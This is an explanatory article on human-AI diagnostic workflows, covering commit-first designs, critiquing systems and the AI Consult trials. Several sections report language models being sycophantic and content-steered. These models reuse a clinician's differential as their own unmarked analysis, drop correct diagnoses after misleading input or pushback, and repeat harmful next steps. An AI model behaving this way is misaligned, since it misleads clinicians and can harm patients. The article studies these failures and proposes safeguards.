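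The measure needs the doctor's initial estimate, which an ordinary AI-first workflow doesn't record. This is a practical reason to have doctors commit first at least some of the time, since a hospital could then see how much they rely on the AI and whether its advice tends to improve their answers. However, the measure doesn't work for most diagnoses, because a doctor deciding between pneumonia and a blood clot can't give an answer partway between them.

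Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. On a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, the average weight given to the AI's estimates was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the experts had only 10 seconds per image, so doctors may rely on the AI more when they are in a hurry.

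The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, but 38, or about 7% of all 560 assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

Yet the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold for the DNA test. If the true figure is 27%, for example, moving from 45% to 24% cuts the error from 18 points to 3 but gives the wrong answer about the test.

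The 7% figure probably includes some changes that the AI didn't cause. An expert who says 26% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task alone to show how often that happens. The figure is also a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Since everyone worked alone in the first session and with the AI in the second, the experiment can't show whether committing to an estimate immediately before seeing the AI's would have helped.

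### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when committing first should improve average accuracy. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor working alone with probability *c*, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Whether the doctor commits first matters only when one is right and the other wrong.

Sometimes the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Committing first lowers the chance that she ends up with the AI's wrong answer by an amount *W*. At other times the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *c*). Committing first then lowers the chance that she ends up with the AI's right answer by an amount *R*. It improves average accuracy when the mistakes it prevents outnumber the corrections it loses:

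(1 − *a*)*cW* > *a*(1 − *c*)*R*

In an invented example, a doctor is right 75% of the time, and committing first makes her 20 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it would be wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 patients. The doctor alone would be right about 750 of these, and committing first would prevent her from switching to a wrong diagnosis for 150 of them. The AI would be right about the other 9,000 patients, including 2,250 whom the doctor alone would get wrong, and committing first would prevent her from switching to the correct diagnosis for 450 of those 2,250. The next table repeats the calculation for less accurate AIs.

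| AI accuracy (invented) | Mistakes prevented per 10,000 patients | Corrections lost | Net effect of committing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 300 | 300 more correct |
| 75% | 375 | 375 | None |
| 90% | 150 | 450 | 300 fewer correct |

When *R* and *W* are equal, whether committing first helps depends only on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate. It helps if the AI is right less often than the doctor, which in this example means less than 75% of the time. This holds even if the doctor and the AI tend to fail on the same hard cases. That overlap reduces the number of cases where only the doctor is right and the number where only the AI is right by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

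Committing first can still help with a better AI if it makes doctors resist wrong advice much more than right advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, *W* would have to be more than three times *R*, and the ratio would have to be even higher if the doctor and the AI often failed on the same cases.

The calculation leaves out any benefit from writing the differential, which the experiments without AI suggest is small but real. It also assumes that the doctor has all the information she needs when she commits to a diagnosis. In a real consultation, an early suggestion could raise her own accuracy by prompting her to ask a better question, as may have happened in Kostopoulou's trials.

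### Average accuracy or protection from the AI's errors

In every row of the table, committing first prevents some mistakes that the AI would have caused. If a hospital judges the two orders by how often the AI misleads its doctors, committing first will look better whenever *W* is above zero. But with the same doctors and software, AI-first will look better on the number of patients who get the right diagnosis once the AI is more accurate than the doctors.

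The mistakes that committing first prevents are also easier to see than those it leaves uncorrected. When a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because of the AI, a reviewer can point to the bad advice, but keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one looks like an ordinary human error. A hospital that investigated only mistakes caused by bad AI advice could overestimate the value of committing first. It may also have legal reasons to prefer that doctors commit first, since jurors may care whether a doctor read a scan before the AI did.

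Wrong diagnoses should also be weighted by the harm they do. Missing a clot can kill the breathless woman, while an unnecessary scan usually does much less harm. In the invented example with an AI that is right 90% of the time, committing first prevents 150 mistakes and loses 450 corrections, so it would be worthwhile if each prevented mistake mattered more than three times as much as each lost correction. But if the doctor tends to overlook clots and the AI suggests them, the lost corrections are the dangerous ones, and weighting by harm counts against committing first.

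The AI's average accuracy may also hide large differences between patients. Xu and colleagues noticed that their AI did better than people when the signs of a skin disease were subtle, but did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the photograph. An AI could be right about 95% of ordinary pneumonias but only half of the clots that look like pneumonia. Committing first would then lower accuracy for patients with pneumonia and probably raise it for those with clots, but the doctor can't tell beforehand which her patient has. A hospital might still know that its AI does badly with certain patients, such as those who have recently had surgery, and ask doctors to commit first for them.

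Individual doctors differ too. In Xu's experiment, the deferential participants had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice. By the calculation above, weaker doctors have the most to gain on average from following a good AI, but they are the least able to recognise when it is wrong. Making them commit first would take away some of the help they need, but they would have little protection from the AI's mistakes if they saw its diagnosis first.

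Fogliato and colleagues propose a compromise in which the doctor sees the AI's answer from the start but has to write down her reasons for disagreeing when the finding is serious and the AI is confident. Doctors would keep most of the AI's help and be less likely to dismiss its answer casually. However, as with an override menu, only doctors who disagree would have extra work, such as one who suspects a clot that the AI has confidently ruled out.

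## What happens to the AI's answer when it sees the clinician's reasoning?

An AI that reads the clinician's differential before producing its own tends to repeat what is on it, even when instructed to work independently. This can help when the clinician is right, but it does harm when the clinician has missed something, which is when a second opinion matters most. Software can avoid the problem by storing the AI's answer before giving the AI the clinician's differential.

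### Why agreement loses its value

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor writes "pneumonia, bronchitis, heart failure" and pastes the list into a language model together with the case. The model generates its answer from all the text it receives, including the list. If it replies with the same three conditions, the doctor may take this as an independent second opinion that found no reason to suspect a clot, when the model may only have followed the list.

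In an example with invented numbers, doctors leave pulmonary embolism off their lists for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have one. An AI working alone lists embolism for 80 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 270 of the other 900. It omits embolism for 650 patients, of whom 20 have one, so the risk for a patient whose AI list omits it is about 3%, down from 10%. If the AI reads the doctor's list first, it lists embolism for only 30 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. It then omits embolism for 880 patients, of whom 70 have one, so the risk is still about 8%, even though the doctor sees the same agreement on her screen.

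*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, reports that participants typically developed their own ideas before using a language model to verify or challenge them. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This is a sensible precaution against the model's influence, but a doctor who includes her ideas in the question also influences the model's answer.

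### Sycophancy and content steering

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) defines the clinical version as abandoning a correct diagnosis to match a user's wrong suggestion. It counts only cases that the model got right before anyone pressured it, which separates sycophancy from ordinary diagnostic errors. In a conversation, the doctor can often notice the change because the model's first answer is still on the screen.

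Content steering is harder to notice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term for a model's reuse of the clinician's diagnoses or next steps in what it presents as its own analysis. The model doesn't mark the borrowed items, and the doctor has no earlier answer to compare. To measure steering, researchers have to run the same case with and without the clinician's input:

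content steering = share of the clinician's items in the AI's answer after it has read them − share in its answer when it works alone

If the AI lists two of the doctor's four diagnoses when it works alone and all four after reading them, the steering is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. Subtracting the initial overlap is necessary because two competent readers will often list some of the same conditions anyway.

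### Three matching diagnoses

The trial by Everett and colleagues, which found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two orders, also found signs that the physicians' answers steered the AI's. Physicians who committed to an answer first pasted it into the system along with the case. The system's instructions told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but the person running the sessions noticed transcripts in which it apparently hadn't. The researchers then checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group.

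In 48% of the commit-first cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent. The model had no physician's answers to read in the AI-first cases, so Everett and colleagues compared its list with what commit-first physicians had written about the same patient. All three diagnoses matched in only 3% of those cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% in the commit-first cases and 24% in the AI-first cases.

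The diagnosis figures represent 14 cases and one case. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers thought of the analysis after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covered only two of the trial's six written cases. Overlap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two.

The model did not always follow other instructions either. In 10% of commit-first cases, it left out the table comparing its answers with the physician's. Telling the model to stay independent is therefore a weaker safeguard than withholding the physician's answers.

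### Expert and misleading input

Lopez and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale, using 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are accounts of difficult cases published with a discussion by experts. They removed the discussion and gave each case to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times alone, 20 times with expert input and 20 times with misleading input.

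The expert input was a differential that included the correct diagnosis, and appropriate next steps. For the misleading input, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the differential and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. In the prompt, they told the model not to mimic the clinician.

With expert input, the correct diagnosis appeared on the AI's list more often in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting to 44.2 points for the version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning. With misleading input, the correct diagnosis appeared less often, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting showed no drop. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

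Part of the 20.4-point gain comes from the AI repeating the expert's list. A program with no medical knowledge that copied the list would include the correct diagnosis every time, but the expert would learn nothing because she had already listed it. The correct diagnosis also moved into first place more often in every configuration. Choosing it from several candidates takes some judgement, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of repetition and judgement.

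The average loss of 5.4 points may understate the danger from a poor differential, because the misleading list still contained the experts' other candidates. Many doctors who miss a diagnosis would write a less complete list.

### Lists from real physicians

Lopez and colleagues also reused 92 answers that physicians had written in Everett's trial. In 25 of them, the physician had left out both the correct diagnosis and the next steps needed to reach it. The researchers ran GPT-4o 20 times for each of these 25, with and without the physician's answer. If we add up their results for the five cases involved, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96% of runs when it worked alone and 61% after reading the physician's answer.

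Most of that loss came from one case, in which nine physicians had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 90.0% of the time on its own, but only 2.2% of the time after reading their answers. In three of the other four cases, its rate did not fall.

In the main experiment, misleading input reduced GPT-4o's correct diagnoses more than any other model's, so these figures are probably close to the worst case. But they show that a doctor who shares her list too early can lose a correct diagnosis the AI would have offered. The AI would usually have offered those nine physicians the diagnosis they had missed, but it almost never did after seeing their answers.

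### Harmful steps and the majority filter

Some of the misleading next steps could injure a patient. One was to send a young adult with unexplained anaemia home with iron tablets. Clinicians rated 246 such steps by the harm they could cause. The table gives the average share that the models repeated.

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of runs |
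|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The last column shows what would remain if software ran the model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. For ten configurations, this filter would remove every repeated step in the "death" category. But it would keep 29.6% of all the steps in that category for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Llama 3.3. It would also discard about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps.

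The comparison makes the filter look better than it would be in practice. The middle column includes steps that appeared in only one of 20 runs, but a doctor who asks once would often not have seen such a step anyway. The filter could also do harm if a hospital applied it to diagnoses. If an AI named a clot in eight of 20 runs, the clot would be worth checking for, but the filter would delete it.

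### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

Lopez and colleagues also tried telling three models that the clinician was not confident and might have made errors. Misleading input had reduced GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and this statement reversed the loss. It also reversed the loss for Gemini 3 Flash, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% that model achieved alone. The models kept their gains from expert input. However, the statement did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the correct diagnosis first.

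The researchers also tried telling the model that its user was inexperienced, and combining the two messages. With these strategies, the average share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For steps that could cause death, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 still repeated between 37% and 52% of those steps at least once, compared with 40.7% without any such message.

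Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should prompt clinicians to flag their uncertainty. This would help a doctor who has doubts, but not one who misses a clot because she is sure the patient has pneumonia. A hospital could add a statement of uncertainty to every case, but it would then be an instruction to the model and would not indicate how sure the doctor was.

Letting the model reason for longer helped in some model families. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when given misleading input, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points with longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, showed no consistent pattern.

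### When the doctor argues back

A model can also change its answer later, when the doctor disagrees with it. Lopez and colleagues asked each model for a single final diagnosis, then argued for the correct one if the model was wrong and for a plausible alternative if it was right. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis every time, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time.

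Active confirmation often requires clinicians to write out their reasons, and this affected the models differently. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 16.5% when the clinician only named it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when given reasons, 42.9% of the time compared with 73.9% without them. Lopez and colleagues speculate that it may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative. A hospital therefore can't assume that a form requiring fuller reasoning will make its AI either more or less likely to defer to the clinician.

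### Newer models

The stronger models released since then seem harder to sway, though not immune. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient repeatedly claim to have a particular wrong disease while adding no new symptoms. When the claim was close to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, more often to a third disease than to the one the patient claimed. Across the nine models tested, a patient who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed a disease. A doctor who types "Are you sure?" may therefore get a different answer without giving the model any reason to change it.

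The claims in that experiment came from patients, and a model might defer more to a doctor. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) included false claims attributed to a doctor named in the patient's record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 accepted these claims only occasionally, but the test used only ten health records. Both studies also measured resistance to explicit pressure, and a model could resist an argument yet still copy from a differential in its prompt.

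### Sealing both answers

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting an independent differential from the AI before entering any human reasoning. This doesn't mean that the doctor has to see the AI's answer first. The software can keep each answer hidden until both are complete:

1. The doctor enters her findings in the record, then writes her differential. The software locks it.
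2. The model receives the record without her differential, in a new session, and the software stores its answer.
3. The software reveals both lists and marks the differences.
4. The doctor examines the differences, with the model's help if she wants it, and then keeps or revises her diagnosis. The software preserves both original lists.

The model can work while the doctor is writing, so sealing its answer doesn't have to add waiting time. For the breathless woman, the doctor locks in "pneumonia, bronchitis, heart failure". The model, working from the full record, lists pneumonia and pulmonary embolism and cites the patient's knee replacement 19 days earlier. When the software reveals both lists, pulmonary embolism appears only on the AI's. The doctor has a specific disagreement to resolve, so she opens the second page of the record, works out the Wells score and decides whether to test for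 a clot.

If the doctor had listed the clot and the AI had not, she could ask it why. If it immediately agrees with her, she shouldn't count that as a second opinion in favor of a clot, because it may only be deferring to her. The software should keep the AI's original answer on the screen during the discussion, since that answer was independent of hers.

None of the trials described here tested this exact sequence. It does not guarantee that the AI will be right, and the doctor and the AI can still miss the same diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever software combines human and machine reasoning. In their experiments, though, the model read the clinician's input before answering, and the only safeguard for its independence was an instruction. With sealed answers, the remaining risk is in the comparison. A plain list of differences gives the model less opportunity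 to favour the doctor than a written critique does, but systems built to comment on a clinician's plan have to read it at some point.

### What the record gives away

Even if a model never receives the doctor's differential, the record may reveal what she thinks. The triage nurse may have written "chest infection?", and an order for antibiotics also suggests an infection. Ly and colleagues' study of triage notes suggested that such notes can anchor doctors, and a language model receives them as input too.

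Deleting the names of diseases probably wouldn't solve this. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared case descriptions of the kind used to test AI with structured information available when patients arrived at the emergency department. Language models diagnosed the patients much more easily from the case descriptions, even after the researchers deleted diagnostic terms from both. Some of the advantage may be legitimate, because the arrival data lacked the patient's account of the illness. But the writer's choice of details can also reflect what the writer already believes. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia may record the fever and the hazy patch but not mention that she never examined the leg.

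AI-written notes can introduce new diagnostic suggestions. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added possible diagnoses to simulated AI notes. The diagnoses were meant to be unsupported by the record, but some reappeared in another model's summary. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries found ten such cases, but judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. If one AI writes "possible pneumonia" in the notes and a second AI reads the notes and suggests pneumonia, the two suggestions are not independent.

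A hospital could reduce the problem by giving the model the vital signs, test results, list of past operations and the patient's own account, while withholding earlier diagnoses and the assessment section of the notes. This would not remove all the framing, because whoever records the patient's account usually puts it in their own words.

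## Is it better for the system to critique the clinician's reasoning than to give an answer?

Critiques have reduced errors compared with no help, but none of the studies described here compared a critique with a plain answer from the same system. In Kenyan clinics, a language model that commented on clinicians' notes improved the diagnoses they recorded but did not measurably improve patients' health. Clinicians often left the model's most serious warnings unresolved, even though they had to click to acknowledge them.

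### How a critique works

A critiquing system comments on a diagnosis or plan that the clinician has already made. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, describes software that reviews the user's proposal against the known circumstances, suggests improvements, points out risks and indicates alternatives. In medicine, the full design works like this:

1. The clinician enters the patient's findings and her own diagnosis or plan.
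2. The software analyses the same findings.
3. It compares its analysis with hers.
4. It reports only the differences that matter, with reasons. If it finds none, it shows nothing.

Suppose the doctor treating the breathless woman enters "pneumonia" and orders antibiotics. A system that gives answers might display a ranked list with pneumonia at the top, which would confirm the doctor's opinion. A critiquing system would leave the diagnosis and the order unchanged and show one sentence: "Knee replacement 19 days ago; this plan does not include a test for a clot."

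She can read that sentence in a few seconds, and it concerns the one thing she left out. A system that critiques also needs less knowledge than one that gives an answer. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, says in a report on critiquing systems that they can work with limited knowledge, which makes them suitable for fields too open-ended to program completely. A program containing only the link between recent surgery and clots could still have produced that sentence, although it couldn't have diagnosed pneumonia.

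The drawback is that when the software makes no comment, the doctor can't tell whether her plan is sound or whether she and the software have both missed the same disease. Critiquing is also a kind of commit-first workflow, so the comments come only after she has taken the history.

### From anaesthetic plans to blood banks

Programs that critique a physician's plan are older than language models. Perry Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, which critiqued a physician's plan for giving an anaesthetic. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. Miller objected that programs which imitate a physician's decisions end up telling physicians how to practise. ATTENDING instead discussed the risks of the physician's plan and the trade-offs between them. This makes sense in anaesthesia, where several plans may be acceptable and each carries different risks.

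ONCOCIN, a program for managing cancer treatment, at first gave physicians a treatment plan, the approach that ATTENDING was meant to improve on. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, call its core a "rule-based expert consultant". In a critiquing version from the 1980s, the physician entered a plan first and the program compared it with its own.

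Both designs relied on physicians entering a plan specifically for the computer. Van der Lei removed that step in HyperCritic, which used the computerised medical record to work out what the physician had done and then commented on it. A doctor who has to keep a record anyway does no extra work, but the program can only comment on what she has written down.

Evidence that critiquing prevents errors came from blood banks. Before a transfusion, medical technologists identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. They test the blood against cells with known markers and rule out antibodies one at a time, so software has many intermediate steps to check. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group of technologists a critiquing system and another group no decision support. Across four test cases, the group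 with the system misidentified antibodies significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

A tiny p-value doesn't measure how large the improvement was, though, and the system was compared with no help. A system that named the antibody might have done as well on cases it understood. The argument for critiquing is stronger for cases the system doesn't understand, because a technologist who has worked out her own answer can check a mistaken comment against it. Bedside diagnosis would also be harder for software to check, since many of the doctor's steps are never entered into the computer.

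### A traffic light in Nairobi

AI Consult is a modern critiquing system built around a language model. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

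Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A critique has to come after the clinician has written something but before she has explained the plan to the patient.

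AI Consult omits one safeguard of the full design, which has the model make its own diagnosis before it reads the clinician's. Language models tend to shift towards the clinician's view, so a green check mark may partly reflect the opinion the model is supposed to test.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, although the two groups they compared add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool in 18 visits would prevent one diagnostic error, which implies diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

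The researchers had an interest in the result. They worked for Penda, which built the tool; OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o; and Nairobi County. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewing physicians. The reviewers were blinded, which protects against some of the bias this could cause, but they agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. They also judged the written record, which can improve without the care improving. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, the kind that fuller notes would reduce most.

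Korom and colleagues also broke down the error rate by the last colour the model gave. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended in red, 35% in yellow and 21% in green. The colours are therefore informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would be wrong about one time in five, in the reviewers' opinion.

### Getting clinicians to respond

At first, the red windows had little effect on whether clinicians resolved the problems, even though clinicians had to acknowledge them. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. It could also calculate the rate for the comparison group, because the software ran the model on that group's notes without showing them the results. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in red.

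Penda then began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and discussed cases in which a red alert had led to better care. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In the first month, before the coaching, the AI group had made 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors than the comparison group, with an interval from 17.1% fewer to 5.6% more. The 16% reduction comes from the seven weeks that followed.

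Coaching may not fully explain the apparent growth in the benefit. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alerts and fixed a delay that had made the model's responses too late to be useful. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap a good deal, so the growth could also be due to chance. The fall in the left-in-red rate is more convincing, because the comparison group shows what would have happened without the tool.

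Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts to avoid problems before the software flagged them. The share of visits in which the model's first check of any part of the record produced a red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Even 35% is a lot for a design meant to interrupt clinicians only when necessary. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first and then slipped back, which might be an early sign of alert fatigue.

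The left-in-red rate could also mislead managers if clinicians learned to clear the warnings without improving care. Suppose a red window appears because the breathless woman's notes don't mention her legs. Her doctor could examine them, or could type "no swelling" without looking, and Penda would count either as a success because the light would no longer be red.

### Better notes, similar patients

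*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the randomized trial that followed, which focused on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

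Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, possibly because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic saw 23% of the AI patients but only 8.6% of the controls. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose treatment at that clinic failed for 5% of patients without AI and 4% with it, compared with 1.7% and 1.6% everywhere else. The failure rate would be lower with AI in both places, but the overall rate would be higher, at about 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, because a larger share of the AI patients came from the clinic with more failures.

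The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many primary care patients also have conditions that get better by themselves, as co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and a better diagnosis of a cold, for example, won't change much.

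A panel of family physicians also rated 2,000 of the visits without knowing whether AI had been used. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnoses (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%) and 71% higher for treatment plans. As in the earlier study, these ratings depend on what clinicians wrote, and clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record. Measures that depend less on wording showed no clear gain. Clinicians in both groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever or to diagnose high blood pressure, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful difference.

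The trial's conditions may also have hidden some of the benefit. It began four days after Korom's study ended, in the same network, so some of the control clinicians had probably already learned from AI Consult. The researchers introduced no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to see how it performed in routine care, so the trial resembled the first month of the earlier study more than the weeks of coaching. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, but the Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

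### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues asked the panel to examine 1,000 red alerts in detail. The panel considered the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

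The panel found 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians disregarded the advice completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses the clinician had followed some of the model's advice. For example, a clinician might have ordered the recommended test but kept an antibiotic that the model had flagged as unnecessary.

A model newer than GPT-4o would presumably give better advice, but if the panel was right, bad advice accounted for only a small part of the problem in these 1,000 cases. Even a model that was always right would have improved the advice in only a few dozen cases and left hundreds of inadequate responses.

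The panel may have been too harsh, because it judged from records. A patient might have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, or the clinician might have seen something at the bedside that made the alert irrelevant. AI Consult required the clinician to acknowledge a red alert but not to explain why she was leaving it unresolved, so a good reason could easily have gone unrecorded.

### Where the loop stays open

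AI Consult begins with active confirmation and ends with passive confirmation. The clinician has to write a diagnosis, which the model then examines. If she changes it after a red alert, the software runs the model again and shows whether the problem remains. But if she clicks "acknowledge" and moves on, nobody learns what she thought of the alert.

The breathless woman's doctor might write "pneumonia", get a red alert about the knee replacement, acknowledge it and prescribe antibiotics. A reviewer who opens the record a month later can't tell whether the doctor considered a clot and had grounds to dismiss it, meant to order a test and forgot, or never read the alert. The software lacks this information too, so it has no basis for following up.

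To make sure clinicians act on a serious alert or explain why they haven't, the system would have to require one of three responses: a changed diagnosis, an order that deals with the problem, or a reason why the alert doesn't apply. A reason such as "Wells score low, no leg swelling, D-dimer negative" would let a colleague check the clinician's judgement. Penda would learn more from even a poor reason than from its left-in-red rate, which combines alerts that clinicians considered and rejected with alerts they never read. Neither study tested such a requirement. Red alerts appeared in more than a third of visits, so clinicians might soon have started typing "noted" instead of giving a reason.

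### Evidence instead of a verdict

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", a different way for software to help without giving an answer. The user chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software sets out the evidence for and against each. It doesn't recommend a diagnosis or judge the user's. This resembles the structured reflection that doctors do on paper, except that the computer helps to fill in the table.

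Software can also ask questions instead of asserting anything. "Has this patient had an operation in the past four weeks?" sends the doctor to the second page of the record without telling her what to conclude. If the question turns out to be irrelevant, she has wasted a minute but hasn't been given a wrong diagnosis to adopt. The designs would treat a doctor who has written only "pneumonia" quite differently:

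| Design | What she sees | If she hasn't thought of a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A ranked list of diagnoses | She learns of it if the AI lists it |
| Critique | A comment on what her plan leaves out | The comment can raise it, if the software recognises the risk |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against pneumonia | Clots don't come up until she enters one |
| Question | "Any operation in the past four weeks?" | She finds the operation but has to see why it matters |

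Evaluative AI helps least when the doctor hasn't thought of the right diagnosis, which is when the breathless woman most needs help. If her doctor considers only pneumonia, the software will give only the evidence for and against pneumonia. It could suggest other hypotheses to examine, but then it would again be influencing which diagnoses the doctor considers.

Designers have proposed many such roles for language models without testing them against one another. *Who Does What?* identifies 17 roles from 113 papers and describes proposals for AI that helps doctors generate hypotheses and gather data. It notes that many proposals of this kind are not compared with existing approaches.

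### Mentioning an option

Just mentioning an option can change what doctors consider. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 intensive-care physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for patients with sepsis. The physicians saw different kinds of AI information, such as a risk estimate, a list of the patient's unusual features, or a summary of what other clinicians had done for similar patients. Each physician worked through four complex cases, one without AI.

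In one case, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of them did. Only one of the six who worked without AI considered them. One physician said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about [diuretics]" without the display. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, a display could prompt physicians to consider a treatment regardless of what it showed about that treatment.

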